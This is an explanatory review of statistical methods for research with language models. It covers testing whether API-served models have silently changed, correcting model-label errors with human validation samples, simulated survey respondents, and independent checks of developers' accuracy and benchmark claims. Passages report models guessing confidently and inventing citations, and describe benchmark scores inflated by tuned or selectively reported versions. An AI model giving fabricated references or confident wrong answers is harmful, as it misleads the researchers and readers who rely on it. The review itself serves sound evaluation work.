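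Gao and colleagues first tried the test on models they had altered themselves. Some were quantized, meaning each weight was stored with fewer digits to save money. Others had a watermark, a hidden statistical pattern in the text. With ten answers per prompt and a 5% false alarm rate, the test typically detected such changes 77% of the time, though it often missed the mildest form of quantization. It could also detect fine-tuning on computer code from the way the model continued Wikipedia articles, so the prompts need not be about the subject of the change.

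They then tested 31 commercial services that offered Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024, and 11 gave answers that differed detectably from those of the weights Meta had published. Each audit cost less than a dollar. Perplexity's services failed every test, and on one measure its version of Llama 3 8B was about as far from the original as GPT-3.5 was. Azure, Deepinfra and Together passed every test. (The paper discloses that Liang co-founded Together.) A failed test shows that a service is different, not that it is worse, and the distance from the original was only moderately related to accuracy on a coding task.

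### Testing without a reference copy

Gao and colleagues could run Meta's weights on their own machines, but nobody outside Anthropic can do that with Claude. A researcher testing Claude has to compare its answers with earlier ones from the same API, which makes the test weaker.

The test can show that a service has changed since the first set of answers, but it can't show that the first set came from the model the company advertised. If the company had served a quantized version from the first day, the two sets would still match. The researcher also needs to have collected the first set before the change. Most published studies did not save repeated answers to fixed prompts, so nobody can now test whether the models they used changed before the companies retired them.

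If the test finds a difference, it does not show the cause. New weights, a new system prompt or a new filter can each change the answers. A researcher could quantize the reference copy of Llama to see whether it then matched the API, but cannot do this with Claude because its weights are not public.

Faults that affect only some requests are especially hard to detect. Under the formula, if a share ε of the answers comes from a different model, the distance is ε² times what it would be if all of them did. At the peak of Anthropic's problems, 16% of Sonnet 4 requests were affected, so ε² is 0.0256 and the distance would be about one-fortieth of what it would be if every request were affected. A test with 250 answers from each period might well miss a difference that small.

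Some newer tests can't be used on closed models. *DiFR* (2025) describes one in which a researcher takes an answer from an API and ranks it among about 100 answers from a local copy of the model. If the two models are the same, every rank should be equally likely. The test depends on probabilities from the local copy, so it works only for models whose weights are public.

### Cheaper ways to keep watch

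Testing only before and after a study can miss a fault that comes and goes in between. Hourly tests would catch more, but running Gao and colleagues' test every hour for a year would cost $146 at GPT-4.1's prices. Chauvin and colleagues' 2025 method would cost 14 cents on the same schedule. They send the letter "x", ask for one token and record the log-probabilities of the most likely candidates. They then average each token's log-probability over several requests, compare the averages from two periods and calculate a p-value by shuffling, as before.

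On 290 slightly altered versions of small open-weight models, this method scored 0.915 and Gao and colleagues' test scored 0.670, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Gao and colleagues' test did worse here than in its original trials partly because many of the changes were tiny, in some cases a single step of fine-tuning. Changes that small may not matter to a researcher who uses a model to label newspaper articles, so the more sensitive test is not always more useful.

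Chauvin and colleagues then monitored 189 services every hour for more than four months and found 37 likely changes, 34 of them in open-weight models. Renting an open-weight model therefore does not guarantee consistency. Most of the services they monitored offered open-weight models, so these counts do not show that closed models are more stable. The method needs log-probabilities, and only 23% of the services they could reach through OpenRouter, a gateway to many companies' models, returned them.

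The 2026 paper by Chauvin and colleagues avoids this requirement by looking for prompts to which a model has two almost equally likely first tokens. At a very low temperature, these "border inputs" are extremely sensitive to changes in the weights. The paper expresses this as a ratio of signal to noise, which in simplified form is:

SNR² = Var(Δz) ÷ T²

Here Δz is how much a small change in the model's weights alters each token's score, and the variance is weighted by the tokens' probabilities. If one token is clearly ahead, it has nearly all the probability at low temperatures, so the variance falls towards zero faster than T² does and the change becomes undetectable. If two tokens are tied, the variance stays above zero, so the ratio of the variance to T² grows without limit as T falls.

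To check whether a model has changed, the researcher first sends many short random inputs three times each at the lowest temperature and keeps those that produce more than one answer. If one of these inputs later produces the same answer every time, the model has probably changed. Chauvin and colleagues found suitable inputs with fewer than 1,500 requests on most of the commercial services they tried. They report that this method costs a thirtieth as much as earlier methods that use only text.

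This will not work for every closed model. As noted earlier, users of GPT-6 Astra cannot lower its temperature, and its visible answer follows hidden reasoning. Researchers who use such a model have to compare whole answers, which takes more requests.

*AgentProv* (2026) applies the same distance to AI agents by comparing how often a model chooses each available tool for a given task. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (2026) introduces a system that tests services continuously and publishes the results on a website. It found large differences between companies offering nominally the same model. Such a public record could be especially useful for closed models because it can supply earlier answers that a researcher did not collect.

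### What companies promise

OpenAI tells customers that a pinned model, one selected by its exact version, is stable and that the company "won't make changes that impact the outputs". Angermeir and colleagues point out that nobody has yet shown how well OpenAI keeps this promise. Researchers could test it with the monitoring methods, at least for models that return log-probabilities or allow a low temperature. A company could also offer cryptographic proof of which model had answered, as discussed later.

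The promise helps only if researchers can select an exact version and the company keeps it available. OpenAI's reference page for GPT-6 Astra lists no dated snapshots. Some older snapshots lasted much longer than the three months OpenAI originally offered. For example, Angermeir and colleagues could still use the June 2023 version of GPT-4 when they reran studies from 2024. But researchers planning a long project cannot count on such an extension.

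In 2025 Anthropic committed to preserving the weights of its publicly released models after it retires them. The company could then reopen a retired model for a replication, but the commitment does not require this, and a scientist cannot repeat an experiment on a stored model without being able to query it.

Dong and colleagues want authors to plan for a model's retirement when they publish. Under their proposed checklist, authors would report the model's exact version, its retirement date if the company has announced one, and what readers should do once the model is gone. Authors can release the raw answers, name an open-weight substitute and report how well it does, or state that exact replication will be impossible. None of the four existing checklists that Dong and colleagues examined includes the retirement date or the plan. Authors could also save ten answers to each of 25 fixed prompts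 at the start and end of a study. For many models this would cost less than a dollar, and later researchers could compare the saved answers with new ones while the model is still available.

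## Measuring a closed model's errors and correcting for them

Researchers can use a validation sample to check whether a closed model's labels were right and to correct the study's result. Saved answers can reveal that the model has changed, but they don't show whether its original labels were right.

### Accurate labels, wrong conclusions

The earlier example of health bills showed how labels that are 95% accurate can create a false difference between two parties. A more accurate model can even do more damage than a less accurate one. Yang and Wang (2026), in *Benchmark Illusion*, simulated 10,000 patients, about half of whom took a new antibiotic. A researcher wants to know whether the drug causes bad reactions and has a model look for them in the patients' notes. In the simulated data, the drug's true coefficient is 1.0, which means that it multiplies the odds of a reaction by about 2.7.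 Three imaginary models gave these results:

| Accuracy | Mistakes | Estimated coefficient | Implied effect on the odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 85.0% | Random | 0.62 | × 1.9 |
| 93.6% | Misses 25% of reactions among patients on the drug, 1% among the others | 0.37 | × 1.4 |
| 93.8% | Misses 3% of reactions among patients on the drug, 30% among the others | 1.43 | × 4.2 |

Random mistakes make the two groups look more alike, so the effect looks smaller than it is. Mistakes that depend on the group can make the estimate too high or too low, and here they distort it more than the random mistakes do, even though there are fewer of them.

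Standard confidence intervals don't account for errors in a model's labels. A 95% confidence interval is a range that should contain the true value in 95% of studies. *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference* (Egami, Hinck and colleagues, 2023) reports a simulation in which labels that were 90% accurate produced intervals that contained the true value only 40% of the time. Labelling more texts with the same model makes this worse, because the interval shrinks around the wrong value.

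Yang and Wang found similar problems in real data. In a trial of a literacy programme with 5,494 American schoolchildren, human graders' scores of the pupils' essays gave an effect size of 0.44. Eight language models scored the same essays and gave effects from 0.19 to 0.35. The model that came closest to the graders' result had scores that correlated with theirs at only 0.65, below the highest correlation of 0.73. In a second study, on whether Russian state television credits officials with good economic news, some models reproduced the published finding and others reversed it. Choosing the model with the best accuracy score may therefore not give a researcher the best answer.

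### How often the choice of model changes the result

In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) use the title phrase to mean wrong conclusions, intentional or not, that result from a researcher's choice of model, prompt or settings. They collected 37 labelling tasks from published social science, such as deciding whether sentences in British party manifestos lean left or right on economics. Eighteen models, including GPT-4o and many open-weight ones, produced 13 million labels.

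The team then tested 2,361 hypotheses about differences between two groups of texts, such as Conservative and Labour manifestos. They tested each one first with the human labels and then with each model's labels. They counted a model's conclusion as wrong if it showed a statistically significant difference that the human labels did not, missed one that the human labels showed, or reversed its direction.

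The best models led to wrong conclusions about 31% of the time and the smallest about 50%. These rates give equal weight to hypotheses with and without a real difference. GPT-4o, for example, found a difference in 26% of the cases where the human labels showed none. Where there was a difference, it missed it in 32% of cases and reversed its direction in 4%. Picking conclusions at random would have been wrong about 62% of the time.

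A dishonest researcher could get much more misleading results by choosing among models and prompts. In the experiment, such a researcher could have produced a false difference for 94.4% of the hypotheses that had none, hidden 98.1% of the true differences, and reversed 68.3% of them. Using only the seven best models, they could still have invented a difference in 69.7% of cases. Readers would have no way of noticing, because a paper that reports a single model and prompt looks normal. Baumann and colleagues recommend that researchers register their models and prompts before the analysis and report every combination they tried.

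Researchers should be most suspicious of results close to the threshold of statistical significance, where error rates approached 70%. The risk of error also varied by task, from 5% for detecting humour to over 65% for some judgments of ideology. Prompt style accounted for less than 1% of the explained variation. Errors were no less likely on tasks where human coders agreed closely.

These figures probably overstate the danger to a careful researcher using a current model. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and the risk fell as models became more capable. A result that moves from just below the significance threshold to just above it counts as a wrong conclusion, even if the estimate has hardly changed. About half of the hypotheses came from splitting texts by keyword, which may not be a comparison anyone would publish. But even when GPT-4o's labels correctly showed a significant difference,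 the estimated size of that difference was off by 41% on average.

### The correction

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, describe a way to use a model's labels without trusting them. Suppose a researcher wants to know what share of a large collection of texts is positive, as an expert would judge it. Let Y be the expert's label for a text (1 if positive, 0 if not) and f the model's label. For every text, Y = f − (f − Y), so the same is true of the averages:

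E[Y] = E[f] − E[f − Y]

The researcher can estimate the first term precisely, because the model can label thousands of texts cheaply. The second term is the model's average error, which Angelopoulos and colleagues call the rectifier. A random sample with both kinds of label gives an estimate of it. If the model alone labels N texts, and the model and the experts both label n others, then:

corrected share = model's average over the N texts − average of (f − Y) over the n texts

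The standard error, which is the typical amount by which an estimate would vary from one random sample to another, is:

standard error = √( Var(f − Y) ÷ n + Var(f) ÷ N )

The calculation requires only the labels. The idea behind it is older than language models: Angelopoulos and colleagues note that survey statisticians call this formula the difference estimator, and *Do We Really Even Need Data?* (2025) connects such methods to double sampling, a technique from nearly a century ago.

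Suppose a model marks 30% of 10,000 texts as positive. In 500 other texts, drawn at random from the same population, the model marks 32% as positive and experts mark 26%. The model wrongly marks 40 of the 500 texts as positive (8%) and misses 10 that the experts marked (2%), so it overstates the share by 6 percentage points. The corrected estimate of the share of positive texts is 30% − 6% = 24%.

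The difference f − Y is 1 for 8% of the texts, −1 for 2% and 0 for the rest, so its variance is 0.10 − 0.06² = 0.0964. The variance of the model's labels is 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. The standard error is therefore √(0.0964 ÷ 500 + 0.21 ÷ 10,000), or about 1.5 percentage points. Using only the 500 expert labels, it would be √(0.26 × 0.74 ÷ 500), or about 2.0 percentage points.

| Method | Estimate | Standard error | 95% confidence interval |
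|---|---|---|---|
| Model's labels, uncorrected | 30% | 0.5 points | 29.1% to 30.9% |
| 500 expert labels alone | 26% | 2.0 points | 22.2% to 29.8% |
| Corrected estimate | 24% | 1.5 points | 21.1% to 26.9% |

The uncorrected estimate has the narrowest interval, but that interval leaves out the most important error. Without a model, the experts would have had to label about 900 texts instead of 500 to match the corrected estimate's precision.

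The corrected figure is lower than the experts' 26% because the model marked 32% of the sample as positive but only 30% of the larger collection. This suggests that the sample happened to contain slightly too many positive texts, so the correction subtracts the same 2 points from the experts' figure.

*PPI++* (2023) refines the method by adjusting how far to rely on the model:

corrected share = experts' share in the sample + λ × (model's share in the collection − model's share in the sample)

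If λ is 0, the estimate doesn't use the model's labels, and if λ is 1, it is the original corrected estimate. The value that gives the smallest standard error is Cov(Y, f) ÷ ((1 + n/N) × Var(f)), where Cov measures how closely the two sets of labels move together. In the example, this value is about 0.7, which gives an estimate of 24.6% and a standard error of about 1.3 points.

### Correcting a comparison

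Most studies compare groups or relate labels to other facts. The approach of Egami and colleagues, called design-based supervised learning, handles this by giving every text a corrected label:

corrected label = g + (R ÷ π) × (Y − g)

Here g is a prediction of the expert's label, based on the model's label and other facts about the text. R is 1 if an expert labelled the text and 0 if not, and π is the probability that the researcher would pick the text for an expert to label. The researcher divides the texts into parts and predicts the labels in each part using only expert labels from the other parts, so that the predictions don't seem more accurate than they are.

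If experts label 500 of 10,000 texts at random, π is 0.05, so each error they find counts 20 times, once for itself and 19 times for similar errors in texts they did not read. If g is 1 for a text and the expert's label is 0, the corrected label is 1 + 20 × (0 − 1) = −19. That makes no sense for a single text, but the corrected labels are right on average, including within each party or treatment group, so the researcher can use them in an ordinary regression.

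For a simple average with randomly chosen texts, this gives the same correction as prediction-powered inference with λ = 1, as Hullman, Broska and colleagues (2026) show in *This human study did not involve human subjects*. Egami and colleagues' version also lets researchers send some kinds of text to experts more often than others, which helps if the interesting kinds are rare. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) demonstrates free software for both methods.

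### What the correction assumes

The researcher must choose the validation sample at random, or at least give every text a known, nonzero chance of being chosen. If the experts label only short or easy texts, the model will probably make fewer mistakes on them than on the rest, and the correction will be too small. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) warns that when a text's chance of having a human label depends on what that label would be, every method gives biased results, including using human labels alone.

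The human labels also have to be accurate. The correction moves the estimate towards the result the experts would have produced by labelling every text, so it will reproduce any mistake they consistently make. Labels from careless coders could therefore make a good model's results worse.

The same version of the model must label both sets of texts. If the company updates the model after it has labelled the 500 texts, the new version might wrongly mark 12% of texts as positive instead of 8%. The model would then overstate the share by 10 points instead of 6, but the researcher would still subtract 6. The corrected estimate would be 4 points too high, and the standard error would not reflect this. The simplest precaution is to mix the 500 texts with the other 10,000 and run them all through the model together.

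The model must not have learned from the validation labels either. A researcher who tries twenty prompts on the 500 texts, keeps the best one and then uses the same texts for the correction will tend to underestimate the model's errors. Choosing the prompt on a separate set of texts is safer. A similar problem arises if the company trained the model on published expert labels, so new labels are safer than old public ones.

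### When it gains little

The benefit depends mainly on ρ, the correlation between the model's labels and the experts'. For an average over a very large collection, n expert labels with the tuned correction give as precise an estimate as n ÷ (1 − ρ²) labels without it. With a correlation of 0.9, 500 labels with the correction match about 2,630 without it. With 0.5 they match about 670, and with 0.2 only about 520. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) shows how to use this correlation to plan how many human labels a study needs.

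A model's accuracy can be a poor guide to whether using it will make an estimate more precise, particularly for rare categories. Suppose 2% of texts are truly positive. A model correctly marks 1.5% of all texts as positive, wrongly marks another 6.5%, and misses 0.5%, so it is 93% accurate. But with 500 expert labels and 10,000 other texts, the original correction estimates the share of positives with a standard error of about 1.2 points, twice what the researcher would get by ignoring the model and using the expert labels alone.

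Tuning λ is meant to prevent this, but the researcher has to estimate λ from the same small sample. *No Free Lunch* (Mani, Xu and colleagues, 2025) showed that, for normally distributed data, the tuned method beats human labels alone only if the correlation exceeds 1 ÷ √(n − 2), where n is the number of human labels. This threshold is 0.2 for 27 labels and 0.1 for 102. With several hundred labels, it is so low that the tuned method is unlikely to do much harm, though it may not help much. The paper also found that using the same labels to choose λ and to calculate the result tends to make confidence intervals too narrow. Researchers can avoid this by splitting the labels in half, using each half to choose λ for the other, and averaging the two results.

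Comparing groups takes more expert labels than estimating a single share. If half the texts in the worked example came from each of two parties, and the model's error rates were the same for both, the corrected difference between the parties would have a standard error of about 2.9 points. The study would usually miss a true difference of 3 points. With 2,000 expert labels the standard error would fall to about 1.7 points, still too large to detect such a difference reliably. A few hundred labels are therefore enough to produce a rough corrected share or detect a large difference, but a study of small effects may need thousands.

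### Tests on real texts

Audinet de Pieuchon, Daoud and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Debiasing Methods for LLM-based Parameter Estimates*, compared the two methods on four datasets of short English or German texts, with labels from four models, including the closed model Claude 3.7 Sonnet. They had expert labels for every text, so they could hide most of them and see how close each method came to the result from the full set. On average, both methods came closer than the available expert labels alone. Egami and colleagues' method usually did best, but on a dataset about misinformation it did worse than using only the expert labels, for reasons the team could not explain. Both methods became unstable with fewer than 200 expert labels.

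Baumann and colleagues found correction less helpful. Combining human labels with the model's labels without correction still gave false positives in 30–38% of cases where there was no difference. A corrected method that chose which texts to send to experts reduced this to the intended 5% with as few as 100 human labels. But the corrections also raised the rate of missed real differences by up to 60 percentage points compared with the uncorrected mixture. Overall, using 1,000 human labels and no model led to wrong conclusions about 20% of the time, which was better on average than any method that used a model.

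Audinet de Pieuchon and colleagues measured how far an estimate was from the right value, while Baumann and colleagues checked whether it fell on the right side of a significance threshold. Some of Baumann and colleagues' datasets were also small. If a collection has 1,600 texts and experts have read 1,000, the model's labels add little. The correction methods help most when the collection is many times larger than the sample experts have read, as with 50,000 newspaper articles. Even then, researchers should publish the result from the human labels alone beside the corrected one.

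Researchers can reduce the number of human labels they need by choosing carefully which texts people check. Gao, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing*, send a text to a person more often when the human label is hard to predict, and account for this uneven selection in the calculation. On Chatbot Arena, a collection of human votes on chatbots' answers, they needed about 870 human labels to get an interval 10 percentage points wide, against about 1,100 for the best rival method. Their intervals also remain valid if the researcher checks the result after every label and stops once it is precise enough. Ordinary confidence intervals generally don't, because each check is another chance for the interval to miss the true value.

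### Simulated survey respondents

*When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026) traces the use of models as survey respondents to a study by Argyle and colleagues, in which a model prompted with descriptions of people's backgrounds reproduced broad patterns in American political surveys. Checking the answers a model gives as an imaginary retired farmer requires answers from real retired farmers, whereas an expert can always label a newspaper article correctly by reading it.

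Many studies compare a model with people on some questions and then trust it on others. Hullman and colleagues argue that this approach can help researchers explore ideas but can't support firm conclusions, because a close match on one set of questions doesn't guarantee a match on another. The first set and its results may have been in the model's training data. Of 53 studies in one review, only one had compared people and models on new scenarios.

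Bang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *What Is a Simulated Respondent Worth?*, measured how good the simulations are by converting their errors into numbers of people. A model is worth r respondents if its average squared error equals that of a random sample of r people:

r = V ÷ G

V is the average variance of one person's answer, and G is the model's average squared error. Sixteen models estimated how people had answered 961 questions from older surveys. Their estimates were as accurate as polls of 6 to 23 people, depending on the model, and Claude Fable 5.2 was the most accurate. A poll of 23 people is typically off by about 10 percentage points on a question that splits 60% to 40%. On 250 questions from polls conducted after the models' training, mostly in the United States and Western Europe, the models were as accurate as polls of 7 to 49 people.

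Claude Fable 5.2 may also have memorised some of the older survey data. It was worth 345 respondents on questions from the General Social Survey, a famous American study, but only 13 to 79 on the other six survey programmes. It did poorly on surveys of populations with less presence online, such as those in Africa and Latin America, which are often the hardest to survey.

Asking several models does not provide a check on their errors. On the older surveys, all sixteen together were only as informative as 25 respondents, because they tended to make the same mistakes. When the best model was wrong by more than 5 points, the second best was wrong in the same direction 93% of the time.

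Real survey results help much more than additional models. On a set of weekly American polls, Claude Fable 5.2 was worth 31 respondents, and adding twelve other models raised this figure by only 1.5. Putting the real results of three other questions from the same survey into Claude's prompt raised the figure to 38.5, and including half the survey raised it to 50.5. When pollsters had asked the same question a few weeks earlier, the old result alone was worth 286 respondents.

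Researchers can combine a simulation with a real survey by counting the model's prediction as r extra respondents. If 60% of 100 respondents say yes, the model predicts 50%, and r is 23, the combined estimate is (100 × 60% + 23 × 50%) ÷ 123, or about 58%. This method reduces the average error over many questions but, unlike the correction for labelled texts, does not remove the model's bias on any single question. For the best model, a tenth of the questions accounted for half of the total squared error, so it would be risky to rely on the method for a single important question.

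The correction for labelled texts can also work for surveys if real people answer the same questions, but so far it has gained little. Hullman and colleagues describe a study of moral dilemmas in which 10,000 human decisions combined with 100,000 simulated ones were as informative as at most 11,275 human decisions alone. In two large social surveys, the gain was at most 14%. When estimating an average, a 14% gain corresponds to a correlation of about 0.35 between the model's answers and people's. Better models may raise that correlation, but only up to a point, because people often answer the same question differently on different days.

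A model can also match the totals for each survey question but combine the answers in ways that real respondents don't. A researcher who wants to know whether opponents of immigration also distrust doctors needs realistic combinations of answers. *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents* (2026) tested this on two surveys. In the main tests, every model reproduced the range of real respondents less well than a crude method that drew each answer independently of the others.

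Some researchers have proposed simulating people who are hard or impossible to survey, including people from the past. There may be no human answers to compare with the model's in those cases, so no statistical method can correct its errors. Hullman and colleagues see more promise in using simulations to choose which experiments to run on real people, but this may still lead researchers to test many effects that don't exist. In a comparison with 156 published studies, models reproduced up to 81% of the main effects but also produced significant results for up to 83% of the effects that had not been significant in people.

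## Whether company claims about truthfulness and ability hold up under independent testing

Researchers usually have to choose a model before measuring its errors on their own texts, so many rely on the developer's published scores. These scores can be accurate and still mislead, because the developer chooses the test, the settings and the model version.

### Right, wrong and declined

Most tests of factual accuracy use short questions with one correct answer. OpenAI released a widely used example, SimpleQA, in late 2024. A second language model marks each answer as right, wrong or not attempted.

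OpenAI's own SimpleQA results for two small models show why it matters to count declined questions separately from wrong answers. Without web search, o4-mini answered 24% of the questions correctly, answered 75% incorrectly and declined 1%. GPT-5-thinking-mini answered 22% correctly, answered 26% incorrectly and declined 52%. On accuracy alone, o4-mini looks slightly better, although it gave nearly three times as many wrong answers.

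Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, built a harder test around this distinction. They work at Artificial Analysis, a company that tests other companies' models. An AI agent wrote 6,000 questions from authoritative sources on 42 topics, in fields such as law, health and engineering. Models have no search engine, and their instructions tell them to answer only if they are confident. If a model gives c right answers, p partly right ones and i wrong ones, and declines a questions, its scores are:

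accuracy = c ÷ (c + p + i + a)

hallucination rate = i ÷ (p + i + a)

Omniscience Index = 100 × (c − i) ÷ (c + p + i + a)

The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions the model failed to get right, so a rate of 81% does not mean that 81% of all its answers were wrong. The table shows some of the 2025 results, with missing figures calculated from the published ones.

| Model | Right | Hallucination rate | Wrong, as a share of all questions | Index |
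|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (high effort) | 39% | 81% | 49% | −10 |
| Grok 4 | 39% | 64% | 39% | about 0 |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 36% | about 49% | 31% | 4.8 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 16% | 26% | 22% | −6 |

GPT-5 gave more than twice as many right answers as Claude 4.5 Haiku, and also more than twice as many wrong ones. This can happen when one model attempts more questions than another.

A model that declined every question would score zero on the index, which would have put it fourth among the 36 models tested. Researchers should therefore look at the shares of right and wrong answers separately.

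### Why models guess

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) traces false statements to two stages of a model's development. During pretraining, a model learns patterns in text, but some facts follow no pattern. If a person's birthday appears only once in the training data, the model has little to help it tell the true date from other plausible dates. Some errors are therefore statistically expected even if the training data contains no mistakes.

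Later training could teach the model to decline such questions, but the usual scoring discourages this. Suppose a model has a 20% chance of guessing a birthday correctly. If a right answer earns one point and anything else earns zero, guessing earns 0.2 points on average and declining earns none. A developer who wants a high score will therefore end up with a model that guesses. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) lists eight widely cited tests that give no credit for admitting uncertainty, including GPQA, MATH and SWE-bench. It adds that the people who compare answers during fine-tuning often prefer confident ones.

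Kalai and colleagues want the creators of the main tests to change the scoring, since one more specialised test of hallucination would do little against many that reward guessing. They suggest telling the model how confident it should be before it answers, and setting the penalty to match. If t is the required confidence, a wrong answer costs t ÷ (1 − t) points. A model that is right with probability p then expects to score:

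p − (1 − p) × t ÷ (1 − t)

This is positive only if p is greater than t. For a required confidence of 90%, the penalty is nine points.

The Omniscience Index subtracts one point for each wrong answer, so a model gains by guessing whenever it is more likely right than wrong. This penalty may suit someone looking for leads, but a historian copying dates into a book would want a much higher one. With a penalty of nine points, all four models in the table would score far below a model that declined every question.

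### The same model, from 5% to 81%

OpenAI reported in its system card that 4.8% of GPT-5's answers in reasoning mode contained a major factual error, while Jackson and colleagues at Artificial Analysis reported a hallucination rate of 81% for GPT-5.

Part of the gap comes from the definition, since the 81% is a share of only the questions GPT-5 failed to get right, and equals 49% of all questions. The tests also differed. OpenAI let the model search the web and used prompts typical of ChatGPT users. Jackson and colleagues allowed no search. They tried their questions on models from many developers and kept only those hard enough to need an expert.

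OpenAI also ran GPT-5 on SimpleQA without search, and it got 40% of the questions wrong. That is fairly close to the independent 49%, given that the questions were different. The independent result therefore does not contradict OpenAI's 4.8%, which applies only to a model that can search and is answering ordinary questions. A researcher who uses the API without a search tool, on a specialised subject, should expect an error rate much closer to the larger figures.

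*SimpleQA Verified* (2025), a recall test from Google researchers, reduced SimpleQA to 1,000 cleaner questions. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro came first, ahead of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4. Gemini also led on OpenAI's original version, which reduces the suspicion that Google's test favours its own model. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025), also from Google, includes a set of questions that reflect what many users want to know, all answerable from Wikipedia. The answers were therefore probably in every model's training data, so the test measures recall of common knowledge and reveals little about how well a model knows the contents of a specialist's archive.

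Current models do much better than those of 2025. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) puts Claude Fable 5.2 first for accuracy on version 1.1 of AA-Omniscience and GPT-6.2 Astra second. Voss (2026), in *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate*, reports that Google's model had the lowest hallucination rate among those that answered at least 45% of the questions correctly. It declined or got wrong at most 55% of the questions, and 4.2% of those were wrong answers, so wrong answers made up no more than about 2.3% of the total. Even if each wrong answer cancelled out nine correct ones, the model would score at least 24 on a scale where declining every question scores zero.

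The version of the test has changed, so these figures do not measure progress since 2025 exactly. The test also invites models to decline to answer. Researchers who leave that invitation out of their prompts, or who require an answer in every row of a spreadsheet, may get a higher rate of wrong answers than the published one.

### References to papers that do not exist

Invented references are an especially awkward error in research because they look like evidence. In 2023 the librarian William Walters and the sociologist Esther Isabelle Wilder had ChatGPT write short papers on 42 topics and looked up the works it cited. They found that 55% of the references from GPT-3.5 and 18% of those from GPT-4 were invented. Many of the references to real works had errors, such as a wrong date or page number.

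Those models could not search for papers. Newer ones can, but false references still get into print. In January 2026, GPTZero reported about 100 of them in roughly 50 (about 1%) of the 4,841 peer-reviewed papers it had scanned from NeurIPS 2025, a leading AI conference. GPTZero sells software for finding such references, so it has a reason to publicise them, but anyone can look up the examples it published. An invented reference does not mean that the paper's experiments are wrong.

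Courts have the same problem on a larger scale. Voss cites a public tracker that had identified 1,598 American court cases with AI-fabricated citations by June 2026, up from roughly 200 a year earlier. Wider use of AI and closer checking by judges would each raise the count, so the increase does not mean the models got worse.

None of these counts measures how often current models invent references. That rate depends heavily on whether the model searched for the paper or produced the title from memory. In either case, authors can catch invented references by looking up every reference before they submit. They also need to read the relevant passage, because a real paper may not support the sentence that cites it.

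### OpenAI's o3 and FrontierMath

FrontierMath is a set of difficult, unpublished mathematics problems that Epoch AI commissioned from mathematicians. In December 2024 OpenAI announced that its new model o3 had solved over 25% of them, when no other model had solved more than 2%. At about the same time, the public learned that OpenAI had paid for the test. Some of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known this either, and Epoch AI later acknowledged that it should have been more open with them.

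OpenAI also had access to most of the problems and their solutions. Epoch AI said that OpenAI had verbally agreed not to train on them, and that Epoch AI was preparing a smaller set whose solutions OpenAI would not see. There is no public evidence that OpenAI broke the agreement. But outsiders had assumed that the questions were secret from every developer, and that secrecy was the main reason to trust a high score.

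In December 2024, OpenAI reported that its o3 model had solved about 25% of the problems in FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark. When OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, Epoch AI tested it and got about 10%. That difference is too large to be luck on a few hundred problems. Epoch AI suggested that OpenAI might have used more computing power, better tools around the model or a different selection of problems. OpenAI had also adjusted the model for speed and everyday use between the December test and the release. OpenAI's December chart had included a lower score, for a more ordinary setting, that roughly matched Epoch AI's result. The 25% may therefore have been accurate for a system that customers could not buy.

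### Meta's Llama 4 on Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena ranks models by the votes of visitors, who type a question, see answers from two unnamed models and pick the better one. When Meta announced its Llama 4 models in April 2025, it advertised that one of them, Maverick, had scored 1417, which put it second on the leaderboard.

Meta had entered an "experimental" version tuned for conversation on the leaderboard, not the version it had released, and it mentioned this only in the small print of its announcement. The experimental version tended to write long, cheerful answers full of emojis. When the Arena's operators added the version that people could download, it ranked 32nd. The operators said Meta had not interpreted their policy as they expected, and they changed the rules.

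Outsiders could settle this case quickly because Meta had published the released model's weights. If a company entered a special version of a closed model, the operators would have no weights to run. They could still compare its answers with those from the public API, using the statistical tests described earlier.

### Reporting the best of many

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) found that Meta tested 27 private versions on Chatbot Arena before releasing Llama 4. A few companies knew they could test several versions privately, publish only the best score and withdraw the other versions. This can raise a company's score even if all its versions are equally good.

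Suppose a company has 20 equally good versions of a model, and each would win exactly half of its votes against a typical rival in the long run. The company tries each version in 200 votes. Chance alone makes the results vary, with a standard error of √(0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 200), or about 3.5 percentage points. The highest of 20 such results is, on average, 1.87 standard errors above the true value:

50% + 1.87 × 3.5% ≈ 56.6%

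The Arena's scale turns a win rate w into a lead of 400 × log₁₀(w ÷ (1 − w)) points, so the company appears to lead its rival by about 46 points. More versions increase the lead, though by less and less:

| Versions tried | Average win rate of the best one | Apparent lead |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.0% | 0 points |
| 5 | 54.1% | 29 points |
| 20 | 56.6% | 46 points |
| 50 | 58.0% | 56 points |

*The Leaderboard Illusion* simulated the same process and also found that 20 versions raised the best score by about 50 points. The effect shrinks as each version gets more votes. With 2,000 votes each instead of 200, the best of the 20 would lead by only about 15 points.

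The Arena's operators defended private testing as a normal way for a company to find its best model. They have a point, because real versions differ in quality, so part of the gain from choosing among them is genuine. New votes on the chosen version can separate a real advantage from luck. In the example, its win rate would fall back to 50%, whereas a better version would keep its lead.

The same arithmetic applies to any test that a company runs privately. A developer can try several prompts, amounts of computing power and tests, then announce the best results. Readers can't correct for this unless they know how many attempts the developer made.

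### Test questions that researchers gave away

Researchers have made some tests less reliable. *Leak, Cheat, Repeat* (Balloccu et al., 2024) reviewed 255 papers that had used GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 and checked them against OpenAI's policy on using customers' data. Many researchers had pasted test questions into ChatGPT's website while OpenAI could train on those conversations. Within about a year, they had exposed roughly 4.7 million samples from 263 tests.

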